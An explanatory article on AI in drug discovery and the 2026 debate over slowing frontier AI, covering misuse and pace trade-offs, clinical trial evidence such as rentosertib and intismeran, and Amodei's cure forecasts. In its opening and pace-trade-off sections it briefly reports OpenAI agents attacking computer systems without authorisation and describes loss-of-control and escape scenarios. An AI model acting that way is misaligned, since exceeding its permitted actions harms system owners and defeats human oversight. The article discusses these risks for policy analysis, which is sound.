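# AI for curing disease and the risks of fast private development

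## The two trade-offs between medical benefit and AI risk

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for new medicines, and many hope it will bring cures years sooner. In September 2026 that hope became an argument in an American dispute over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve these models more slowly. Opponents replied that delay would hold back life-saving medicines.

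In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Delaying a beneficial technology leads to more deaths and illness of this kind. Amodei still wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slower pace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

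Some of the opposition had little to do with medicine. President Donald Trump called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that he also praised AI as an engine of economic development and said that China would do nothing to hold it back. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, attributed the medical objection to "AI advocates" and answered it by pointing to the thin clinical record of AI-derived drugs. Two months later, Newton (2026), in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, made the same objection, asking why anyone should wait because of speculation when AI was already helping physicians treat patients.

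In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted at length. Andreessen wrote that AI could save lives "if we let it", and listed car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death that AI could fix. But a government could restrict AI in different ways. It could forbid the public to use a program that designs viruses, or it could limit how quickly companies build the next general-purpose model. These measures would deprive patients of different benefits and protect people from different dangers.

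### Misuse and pace

The *misuse trade-off* concerns particular capabilities. A tool that helps a chemist design a medicine may also help someone design a poison, and one that helps a biologist understand a virus may help someone make it more dangerous. Someone has to decide which capabilities to restrict and who may use them. Tighter restrictions hinder honest researchers but leave less room for the rare person who wants to do harm.

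The *pace trade-off* concerns time. Faster progress in general AI may bring cures sooner, but it leaves less time to prepare for what else the technology brings. Amodei names three dangers:

- Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or bioterrorism.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The attack by OpenAI's agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could do a great deal.
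- Economic disruption covers harms such as the loss of jobs faster than workers and governments can adapt.

Biological misuse is therefore part of both trade-offs, which is probably one reason people confuse them. In the pace trade-off, it is one danger among several, and the others need not involve biology. For example, an AI system that writes software could escape its developers' control even if it had never processed biological data.

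The two trade-offs also call for different evidence. To judge a restriction on a biological tool, one would want to know how much legitimate work it blocks and the tool's uplift, meaning the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with other resources, such as textbooks and search engines. To judge the pace of general AI, one would want to know how many months or years sooner faster development would bring cures, and how much a delay of the same length would lower the probability of a catastrophe. A person could reasonably favour strict controls on biological tools and rapid progress in general AI, or the reverse.

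### Policies that address one and leave the other

A refusal mechanism is one policy aimed at misuse. The developer trains or configures a model to decline requests that look like work on a biological weapon. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, list such mechanisms among the ways to reduce biosecurity risk in closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. They also note that many beneficial tasks are hard to tell apart from malicious ones, so a filter that stops an attacker may also stop someone working on a vaccine. The filter barely affects the pace trade-off. The company can still release its next model on the same day as before, and the filter does nothing to keep an autonomous system within its instructions or to protect anybody's job.

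Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development. Amodei proposes, among other steps, that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement would give engineers more time to study how their models fail, but it would do nothing about a biological design program that somebody has already downloaded. It also wouldn't take away the tools that doctors already use, which weakens Newton's version of the objection. The help that physicians get from AI today is a good reason to keep today's AI, but it supports rapid progress only if the next models would help patients substantially more.

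The two trade-offs are not completely separate. Frontier models can now help with biology, and Lu and Lewis recount that in May 2025 Anthropic announced it could not conclusively rule out that its latest model could supply dangerous knowledge about bioweapons. Safeguards against that take time to build and test, so slower AI development would give biosecurity teams some more time. Requiring each model's biological safeguards to pass a test before the model goes on sale would also delay some releases. However, these are side effects, and a government could try to reduce biological risk without taking a view on how fast general AI should advance.

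The United States did something close to this in 2025, when the same administration loosened its approach to AI in general and tightened its approach to dangerous biology. Lu and Lewis describe a shift in federal policy away from frameworks for "responsible development and use" of AI and towards American dominance of the industry. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, stopped funding experiments that give pathogens new capabilities, citing the biosecurity risk.

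### Where the term "dual use" comes from

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Officials first applied the phrase to goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools and nuclear equipment, whose export they wanted to control. It spread to the life sciences in the early 2000s. In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and later that year someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms. A committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink then studied how to keep biology open without helping terrorists. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same techniques can be used to improve human life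 and for bioterrorism, and proposed that experts review seven classes of experiment before scientists carried them out. The government set up an advisory board. Because almost any biology could be misused somehow, the board in 2007 reserved the label "dual use research of concern" for work whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

The standard example in AI drug discovery is MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules. It normally penalises molecules that are likely to be toxic, which keeps it harmless, but its users can change this setting. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty, and the program generated thousands of candidate poisons on a computer.

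Lu and Lewis think the dual-use framing is useful but has narrowed the debate. It leads policymakers to weigh total risks against total benefits, and to look for rules that remove the worst dangers while reducing the benefits as little as possible. Measures that would simply increase the benefits then get too little attention. For example, Lu and Lewis want governments to pay for AI-enabled work on new antibiotics and treatments for ultra-rare diseases, because the market gives companies too little reason to invest in them. This also matters for the pace trade-off, since such spending might make some medicines available sooner without anyone having to build general AI faster.

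### Two kinds of model

The frontier models in the September dispute are general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Their developers train them on large amounts of text and computer code, and the same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and summarise the literature on a disease. A specialised biological model is an AI model trained on biological or chemical data for tasks such as predicting protein structures or designing molecules. Lu and Lewis give two examples, ESM3 and Evo 2. ESM3 predicts the structure and function of proteins and designs new ones. Evo 2 works with DNA and can design new genomes up to the size of a bacterium's. Lu and Lewis describe both as open source, so others can download and run them, and a refusal mechanism offers little protection once a model is running on somebody else's computer.

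General and specialised models can work together. A scientist might use a general model to search the literature and frame a precise question, and a specialised model to propose molecules that could answer it. A laboratory then has to make and test those molecules, because the designs are only predictions. The results go back into the model, and the process repeats. Lu and Lewis call this the design–make–test–analyse cycle and expect AI to take part in every stage, including directing experiments with little human oversight.

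The pacing Amodei proposes applies to frontier companies and their models, so specialised models could keep improving in the meantime. How much a delay would set back medicine depends heavily on how much of the work these specialised models can do without a better general model. The misuse trade-off arises with both kinds. A specialised model might produce a harmful design, while a general one might explain to a novice how to do laboratory work they could not have managed alone.

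### From a target to an approved drug

"Curing disease" is the end of a long process, and AI can speed up one part of it while the others take as long as before. A new drug usually passes through these stages:

1. Researchers choose a target, most often a protein whose activity contributes to the disease.
2. They look for a molecule that acts on the target, and then alter it until it is potent enough, reaches the right tissue and does not poison the patient.
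3. They test the candidate in cells and animals, and ask a regulator for permission to give it to people.
4. Phase I of the clinical trials mainly tests safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers.
5. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, typically in up to a few hundred patients. Many candidates fail here, and Primack and Rychlewski report that those found with AI still run into the same bottleneck.
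6. Phase III tests the drug in large groups, often thousands of patients, and usually compares it with a placebo or the best existing treatment.
7. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

The whole path commonly takes more than ten years, and most candidates that enter Phase I never reach patients. A model that cut the second stage from three years to one would save two years at most. It would save many more lives if it also picked molecules less likely to fail in Phase II. Whether slower AI means later cures therefore depends on which of these stages better AI would shorten, and by how much.

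### What private development means

Private companies build nearly all frontier models in the United States, and they decide what to build, how fast to build it and which safeguards to add. In the two trade-offs, they decide which requests to refuse and when to start training the next model. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, which makes the risks worse.

Pharmaceutical companies are private too, but they need a regulator's permission before they test a drug in people and again before they sell it. An American AI company needs no comparable licence to train a new frontier model. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Huang saw no need for new regulation and argued that companies worried about a product should wait to release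 it until they knew it was safe. Under that approach, the company that stands to profit from releasing a product would also decide whether it is safe.

The companies' freedom has limits. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration began to restrict the release of some frontier models, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These measures controlled who could use a finished model and when, but the companies still chose what to train next.

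## What AI does in drug development and what it has delivered

AI has so far changed the early stages of drug development, in which scientists look for targets and molecules, much more than the clinical trials that follow. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI can shorten early discovery by 30 to 40 per cent. Evidence from patients is more limited, and most of it comes from a small Phase II trial of a drug for scarred lungs and a large Phase III trial of a cancer therapy that uses algorithms for one decision.

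### Choosing a target

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used a program called PandaOmics to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the researchers trained the program's models on genetic and other molecular data from patients, and on texts such as scientific reports and trial results. The models returned possible target proteins, which the researchers then filtered, favouring those that a small molecule could probably act on and that were new enough to patent.

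The search led to TNIK, an enzyme that helps activate the cells that make scar tissue. At that point, its value as a drug target was only a hypothesis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) notes that earlier targets for this disease had not led to effective treatments.

AI can also look for new uses for existing drugs. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) describes the AI system Robin, which proposed using ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Doctors already know how ripasudil behaves in people, which saves some work, but only a trial can show whether it protects the sight of patients with macular degeneration.

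### Predicting structures and designing molecules

Scientists next want to know the target's shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. It has done this for about 200 million proteins, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI in medicine, and a structural clue that used to take months or years can now take minutes. But AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape, while a real protein changes shape with the temperature and with whatever is bound to it. Even high-confidence predictions can differ in detail from the structures researchers measure, so a chemist whose design depends on the exact shape of a pocket still has to check it by experiment.

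A design model proposes molecules based on the target's structure and a set of desired properties. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that, for TNIK, the system generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular spot on the enzyme. The final design also has a water-repelling part that fills a deep pocket nearby. Other programs search for molecules instead of inventing them. A guest on Science Friday described searching many billions of molecules for those that fit a protein's active site.

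A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target, and few ligands become drugs. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that databases list more than a million biologically active ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to avoid affecting most other proteins and make the patient better.

### Laboratory testing

Chemists make the most promising designs and measure their effects. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a general model used specialised tools to design proteins. DeepTech reports that an outside laboratory made 1,320 of the proposed proteins and found that 354 bound their targets. Drug Target Review describes a result more useful than binding alone, in which an AI platform called CAMPER designed a short protein fragment that kills *Staphylococcus* bacteria in laboratory tests.

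Laboratory work is the slow part of the design–make–test–analyse cycle. A model can generate millions of molecules in a few hours, but a laboratory can make only a small fraction of them. Ranking candidates well may therefore be more useful than generating extra ones, because it can spare chemists months of work on molecules that would fail.

Ren and colleagues took about 18 months to go from choosing TNIK to nominating a candidate for formal preclinical work. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. Insilico estimated that this stage cost about $150,000. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that both the time and the cost are the industry's own figures. The molecule reduced scarring in several organs in animals, and 78 healthy volunteers then took part in a Phase I trial.

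### Selecting patients and running trials

In the clinical stages, a model may use scans, gene sequences and medical records to estimate which patients are likely to respond, what dose to give or which hospitals will recruit quickly. These uses are already common. DeepTech reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016, though some used AI only to analyse trial results or control manufacturing quality.

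Choosing treatments for individuals is harder. Hospitals hold huge numbers of cancer records, but once researchers divide patients by subtype, mutation and earlier treatment, a group may contain only a few people, leaving the model with the least data where an individual choice would matter most. Researchers also cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If doctors tend to give a drug to healthier patients, a model may wrongly attribute their better outcomes to the drug. A randomised trial avoids this error because chance decides who gets the drug.

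AI is unlikely to remove most of the expense of trials soon. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that it would probably help with statistics and regulatory documents, but not with enrolling and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites. Development has been slowing down. Roland (2026) found in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that timelines in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients. Faster computers also cannot shorten the wait to see whether a drug works against a slowly progressing disease.

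### The rentosertib trial

Insilico's TNIK drug, rentosertib, is probably the best test so far of a drug for which AI helped to choose the target and design the molecule. In a Phase IIa trial in China, researchers randomly assigned 71 adults with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis to four groups of about equal size. For 12 weeks, three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. All participants could stay on their usual medicines.

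The researchers mainly tested the drug's safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. In the 60 mg group it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. The rise is encouraging because this disease normally makes breathing worse, and it is larger than the roughly 80 millilitres that *TechBio 3.0* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients. Side effects were mostly tolerable, although a few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

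However, each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted the average considerably. Sixteen of the 71 patients withdrew. The headline figure comes from the most successful of three doses, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the real effect. Twelve weeks is too short to tell whether rentosertib slows the disease over years or helps patients live longer.

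The Phase III trial should resolve some of this. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, reports that Insilico announced the trial on 7 July 2026 and that the first patient received a dose on 9 September. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients.

### The Moderna and Merck cancer therapy

Moderna and Merck's therapy, intismeran, has much stronger clinical evidence, but AI plays a narrower part in it. Patients receive it after surgery to remove melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Technicians sequence each patient's tumour and normal tissue to find mutations that only the tumour has. Algorithms then rank the abnormal protein fragments these mutations produce, called neoantigens, by how well they should work as immune targets. The manufacturer puts the instructions for up to 34 of them into a strand of mRNA made for that patient. The patient's cells then make the fragments,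 which prompts immune cells to attack any remaining cancer cells that carry them.

In the Phase III trial, INTerpath-001, researchers randomly assigned 1,137 patients to receive pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a standard drug that releases a brake on immune cells, with either up to nine injections of intismeran (757 patients) or a placebo (380 patients). Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were getting. In October, Steinzor (2026) reported the full results in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*. After two years, 82.2 per cent of the intismeran group were alive without a recurrence, against 70.0 per cent of the placebo group. The hazard ratio was 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), meaning that the risk of recurrence or death at any given time was 42 per cent lower with intismeran. The risk of death or of the cancer spreading to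 distant parts of the body was 38 per cent lower.

The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving the injections. After that, recurrence or death was 58 per cent less likely with intismeran. That figure covers only people who had no recurrence in the first six months, so the 42 per cent is a better guide for someone deciding whether to start. Severe side effects were about equally common in both groups.

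In the German expert briefing *mRNA-Impfung verringert Rückfallrisiko bei Hautkrebs* (Eigentler, Ugurel and colleagues, 2026), the dermatologist Thomas Eigentler calculates that doctors would have to treat about nine patients to prevent one recurrence within two years. He expects the data to be enough for approval but adds that nobody yet knows whether the therapy prevents recurrences for good or only postpones them. Patients who relapse can get other effective drugs, so fewer recurrences don't always mean longer lives. The trial has not yet shown a statistically significant difference in overall survival. One expert has suggested a price of several hundred thousand euros per patient, which may limit who benefits. Some analysts doubt that the therapy is better value than giving immunotherapy before surgery.

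No one knows how much of the benefit comes from AI. As DeepTech points out, no group in the trial received a vaccine with neoantigens chosen by another method. A simpler ranking method might have done nearly as well, or much worse. Primack and Rychlewski think the trial shows AI helping more with decisions about individuals than with drug development. That seems a little too strict, since each patient gets a new mRNA product whose content depends on the algorithms' selections. Even so, the trial tested the whole treatment, which is mostly immunology and manufacturing.

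### Why the clinical effect has been small

In August 2026 an assessment of the field in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by Andreas Bender, called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". According to Shaywitz, a co-author, the team asked why AI is used throughout the industry but has not visibly improved its productivity figures. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost or the chance of success at different stages of drug development. The largest gains came from better success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase II. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding ligands, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for that task.

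To do well, AI needs many relevant observations, a clear objective, and feedback that is quick, cheap and reliable. Protein folding met these conditions unusually well because decades of experiments had supplied correct answers and proteins fold in similar ways across species. Medical imaging also suits AI because it has standard formats and often a definite answer. A 2025 study that DeepTech cites found that 723 of 950 AI medical devices authorised by the FDA were for radiology.

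Drug trials offer much worse conditions for AI. Researchers want to know whether a patient will recover, but before a trial they can measure only substitutes, such as the response of cells in a dish. These measurements depend heavily on the cell type, the dose and sometimes the laboratory, so pooling them can mislead. More data doesn't help if the substitute is a poor guide to what happens in patients. Primack and Rychlewski quote the science writer Derek Lowe, who wrote in discussing the paper that researchers do not know how to clean up and sort such data for machine learning, and that "we don't even know if it can be" done.

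Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, similarly argues that AI has become good at making molecules for a known mechanism, but scientists often do not know which mechanism drives a disease. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved only 37 targets. If companies focus on the same few proteins, faster chemistry will mostly give them more drugs for those proteins. Koller still expects AI to transform health once scientists have measured much more human biology.

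It is probably too early to judge AI by drug approvals, because few AI-derived drugs have had time to finish Phase III. Even an excellent molecule that a model designed in 2021 would probably still be in trials. But the lack of time is a weaker defence of companies that promised much shorter timelines. Primack and Rychlewski report that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

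Better measurements could ease the problem. If a blood test reliably predicted the outcome of a disease, trials could end sooner and models would have useful data to train on. But proving that such a test works requires following patients for years, and any one company has less reason to pay for that research because its competitors would benefit too. Shaywitz therefore sees a role for public funders and disease foundations.

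### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

Success rates give a more direct comparison, though the samples are small. The best-known estimate came from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2024. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by BCG consultants Meier, Markey and van Langen, describes it as a first analysis of "AI-native" biotech companies. ProMarket reports BCG's figures and puts the sample at about two dozen molecules. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a similar analysis by the data company PitchBook. Roland's figures, from May 2026, are the newest.

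| Source | Programmes counted | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, in ProMarket | AI-discovered molecules | 80–90%, against about 50% historically | About 40%, the same as historically |
| PitchBook, in BioSpace | AI-native biotech companies | 80–90%, against 40–65% for the industry | 40%, against 29% for the industry |
| Roland | AI-enabled programmes at small companies | 75%, well above similar programmes without AI | About the same as similar programmes without AI |

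The first two estimates agree that about 40 per cent of AI-derived drugs passed Phase II, which is close to BCG's historical average and above PitchBook's. PitchBook counted only ten completed trials, so one more success would have raised its rate by ten percentage points. A drug that does well on safety can still disappoint later. In a mid-stage trial, a drug for a neurovascular condition from Recursion, a prominent AI drug company, was safe, but there was little evidence that it worked, according to Fortune (2025).

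A better Phase I success rate would still help. At BCG's historical rates, about 50 of every 100 conventional drugs that enter trials pass Phase I, and 20 of those pass Phase II. If 85 passed Phase I and the Phase II rate stayed at 40 per cent, 34 would reach Phase III. Raising the Phase II rate to 68 per cent and leaving Phase I unchanged would also get 34 drugs to Phase III, but with only 50 expensive Phase II trials instead of 85. That saving is one reason improvements in Phase II matter so much.

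Roland argues that if AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and the 2026 figures do not show this. The argument is reasonable, but other causes could explain part of the advantage. Most of the programmes Roland counted used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew. Such a drug may be safer partly because earlier drugs had shown what acting on that target does to the body. Roland also notes that the sample is small and that industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before. There are too few Phase III results to calculate a useful success rate.

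### What counts as an "AI-discovered drug"

All these comparisons depend on which drugs count as AI-discovered, and the industry has no agreed rule. Andrew Radin, the head of a drug discovery company, told Drug Discovery News that the term AI had become almost meaningless. He said the AI toolbox includes logistic regression, a statistical method available in Excel, and that somebody has surely used it in developing older drugs that nobody calls AI-discovered.

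A strict definition of an AI drug might require AI to have found both the target and the molecule. Rentosertib would qualify, but Roland found only a handful of programmes that combined the two. A looser definition would include any molecule that AI helped to design, even if people chose the target without it. An even looser one could include any drug whose makers used AI at some stage, which would cover many of the 500 FDA submissions. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026, but warns that the estimate's publisher used its own classification. Counting companies is no more reliable, because an AI-native company may develop a drug by ordinary means and an old pharmaceutical company may use AI heavily.

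Whether an AI-discovered drug has already succeeded in Phase III depends on the definition. In June 2026, Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial, and Takeda plans to apply for FDA approval. Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began designing the drug around 2016, using physics-based calculations of how strongly a molecule binds, and its target was already well established. IntuitionLabs therefore treats the "AI-discovered" label as contested. If zasocitinib counts, another Schrödinger drug, SGR-2921, probably should too. The company stopped developing it in August 2025 after two patients died from treatment-related causes. By IntuitionLabs' count, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug as of October 2026.

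## How much sooner AI could bring cures

AI-derived drugs have a limited clinical record, and it does not settle how soon cures could arrive, because the boldest forecasts are about AI systems that did not exist when those drugs entered trials. Whether those forecasts are plausible depends on how quickly better AI could find good treatments and how long it would then take to show that they work.

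### The argument of "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, makes the most detailed case for very fast medical progress. It concerns the years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a model would do a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments for robots or human technicians to carry out. Amodei predicts that it could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in the next 50 to 100.

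Amodei doesn't expect intelligence alone to be enough. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. He lists five things that could:

- Speed of the physical world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data: biologists have a lot of it, but little that isolates one cause from thousands of others.
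- Complexity: nobody can predict some systems far ahead, however clever they are.
- Human constraints: these include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws: no amount of intelligence can get round them.

His case for a tenfold speed-up starts with his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talent would produce more of them. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Some also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. And because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them at the same time. He doubts AI could speed things up a hundredfold,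 since some experiments must still happen in sequence.

These are guesses, as Amodei says. The repeated success of a few scientists has other possible explanations, such as better equipment and access to the best students. But the CRISPR example is hard to dismiss because the missing step was an idea.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs many patients to detect a small benefit. That number falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and expects excellent drugs to take about a year from start to finish, with "a few tries" for each problem. But conditions for the vaccines were unusually favourable. Infections were so common that the trials soon had enough cases to compare, and governments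 paid for manufacturing before the results were in.

### What he predicted for each disease, and how the forecast changed

In 2024, Amodei thought cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more, though some rare cancers might persist. He expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's disease but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He predicted better treatment for heart disease and guessed that most mental illness could probably be cured, though he noted that he was no expert in psychiatry.

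His reasoning does not fully support the cancer figure. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades and concludes that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and a 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, a gain that AI-designed drugs would not repeat.

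Amodei has restated the forecast several times. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI might make medical progress ten times faster and double the human lifespan, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that in August 2026 he conceded on social media that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. In September he again said most major diseases could be cured in five to ten years. Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported this, and also that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it does, it would be an early example of the kind of discovery his argument needs, though one example is little evidence of how often such discoveries will happen.

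In a video for prospective Anthropic shareholders on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. This version of his prediction drew the most criticism.

In 2024 Amodei wrote that all this might happen in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, which means between 2031 and 2036. The video's deadline is also 2036, but the qualifications have changed. In 2024 he allowed for stubborn cancers and for patients whose brains Alzheimer's had already damaged, and a disease that still kills or disables people is not a relic of the past. He also counted from the arrival of powerful AI, and in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still put that a year or two away if progress continued. Adding 5 to 10 years gives a range of roughly 2032 to 2038, which extends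 past the video's deadline.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made similar forecasts. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that Hassabis has spoken of a possible "end of disease" within the next decade. Hassabis has also said that AI could cut a ten-year process to months or even weeks, but reports differ on which process he meant. Shrivastav takes him to mean drug discovery, which would leave trials as long as before. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, takes him to mean drug development, which consists mostly of trials. Hassabis added that predicting protein structures is only one part of making a medicine.

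### Which premises the critics dispute

*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician by training who was Germany's health minister from 2021 to 2025, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Some other doctors and medical experts accept that AI could play an important role against these diseases, but say that long trials rule out a complete cure in that time, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (TechSpot, 2026). They dispute Amodei's premise that trials of excellent drugs can be short.

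How much trials would delay a cure depends on the disease. If a cancer kills most patients within a year, a trial would quickly show that a cure works. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to treat healthy people and wait to see who develops dementia.

The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* that cancer is "more than one thing" and will take more than a decade to eradicate. According to Transformer, cancer is over 200 different diseases. Amodei acknowledged this variety in 2024. Teams of AI agents could study many cancers at once, but each treatment would still need a trial with patients.

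Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, doubts that AI can find working drugs on its own. Ramesh reports that Vertex evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a working drug. This is useful evidence about the products companies were selling, but weaker evidence about the much more capable systems in Amodei's forecast.

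In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that cures are held back by poor data, biological complexity, regulation and badly aligned incentives, rather than by a lack of intelligence. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. She notes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat. When her father developed the oesophageal cancer that killed him, about 20 per cent of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later the figure was 21.9 per cent.

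The survival figures show how little some patients have gained from decades of research. The doubling times are weaker evidence against Amodei's claim that inventions like CRISPR are rare because very few people can make them. They probably reflect the volume of published work, and scientists could publish millions of routine papers without producing another invention of that kind.

Niko McCarty, a science writer, agrees with much of Amodei's account of the bottlenecks but doubts that AI could get past them soon. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* is about work on cells rather than clinical trials. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it, and even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has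 hundreds of genes whose purpose is unknown. McCarty therefore argues that biologists would need faster experiments and better measurements before they could use a superintelligence to its full potential. Cheaper DNA would help, for example, but its price fell 200-fold after 2000 and then stopped falling in 2020.

Amodei expects AI to invent the better tools itself. Someone interviewed in Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* imagines asking perhaps hundreds of millions of AI agents for the smallest set of experiments that would teach us what we need to know about the human body. That could save a lot of time, since many experiments turn out to be uninformative. But the agents could plan well only if they knew what might go wrong. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to discover that a chemical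 leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A smarter investigator might have suspected the gasket sooner, but a robot would have had to notice the oily film on the dish.

Some measurements can't be hurried. According to Transformer, measuring the contents of a tumour cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, says nobody can practically scale up measurements of primate lifespan.

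### The bottleneck calculation

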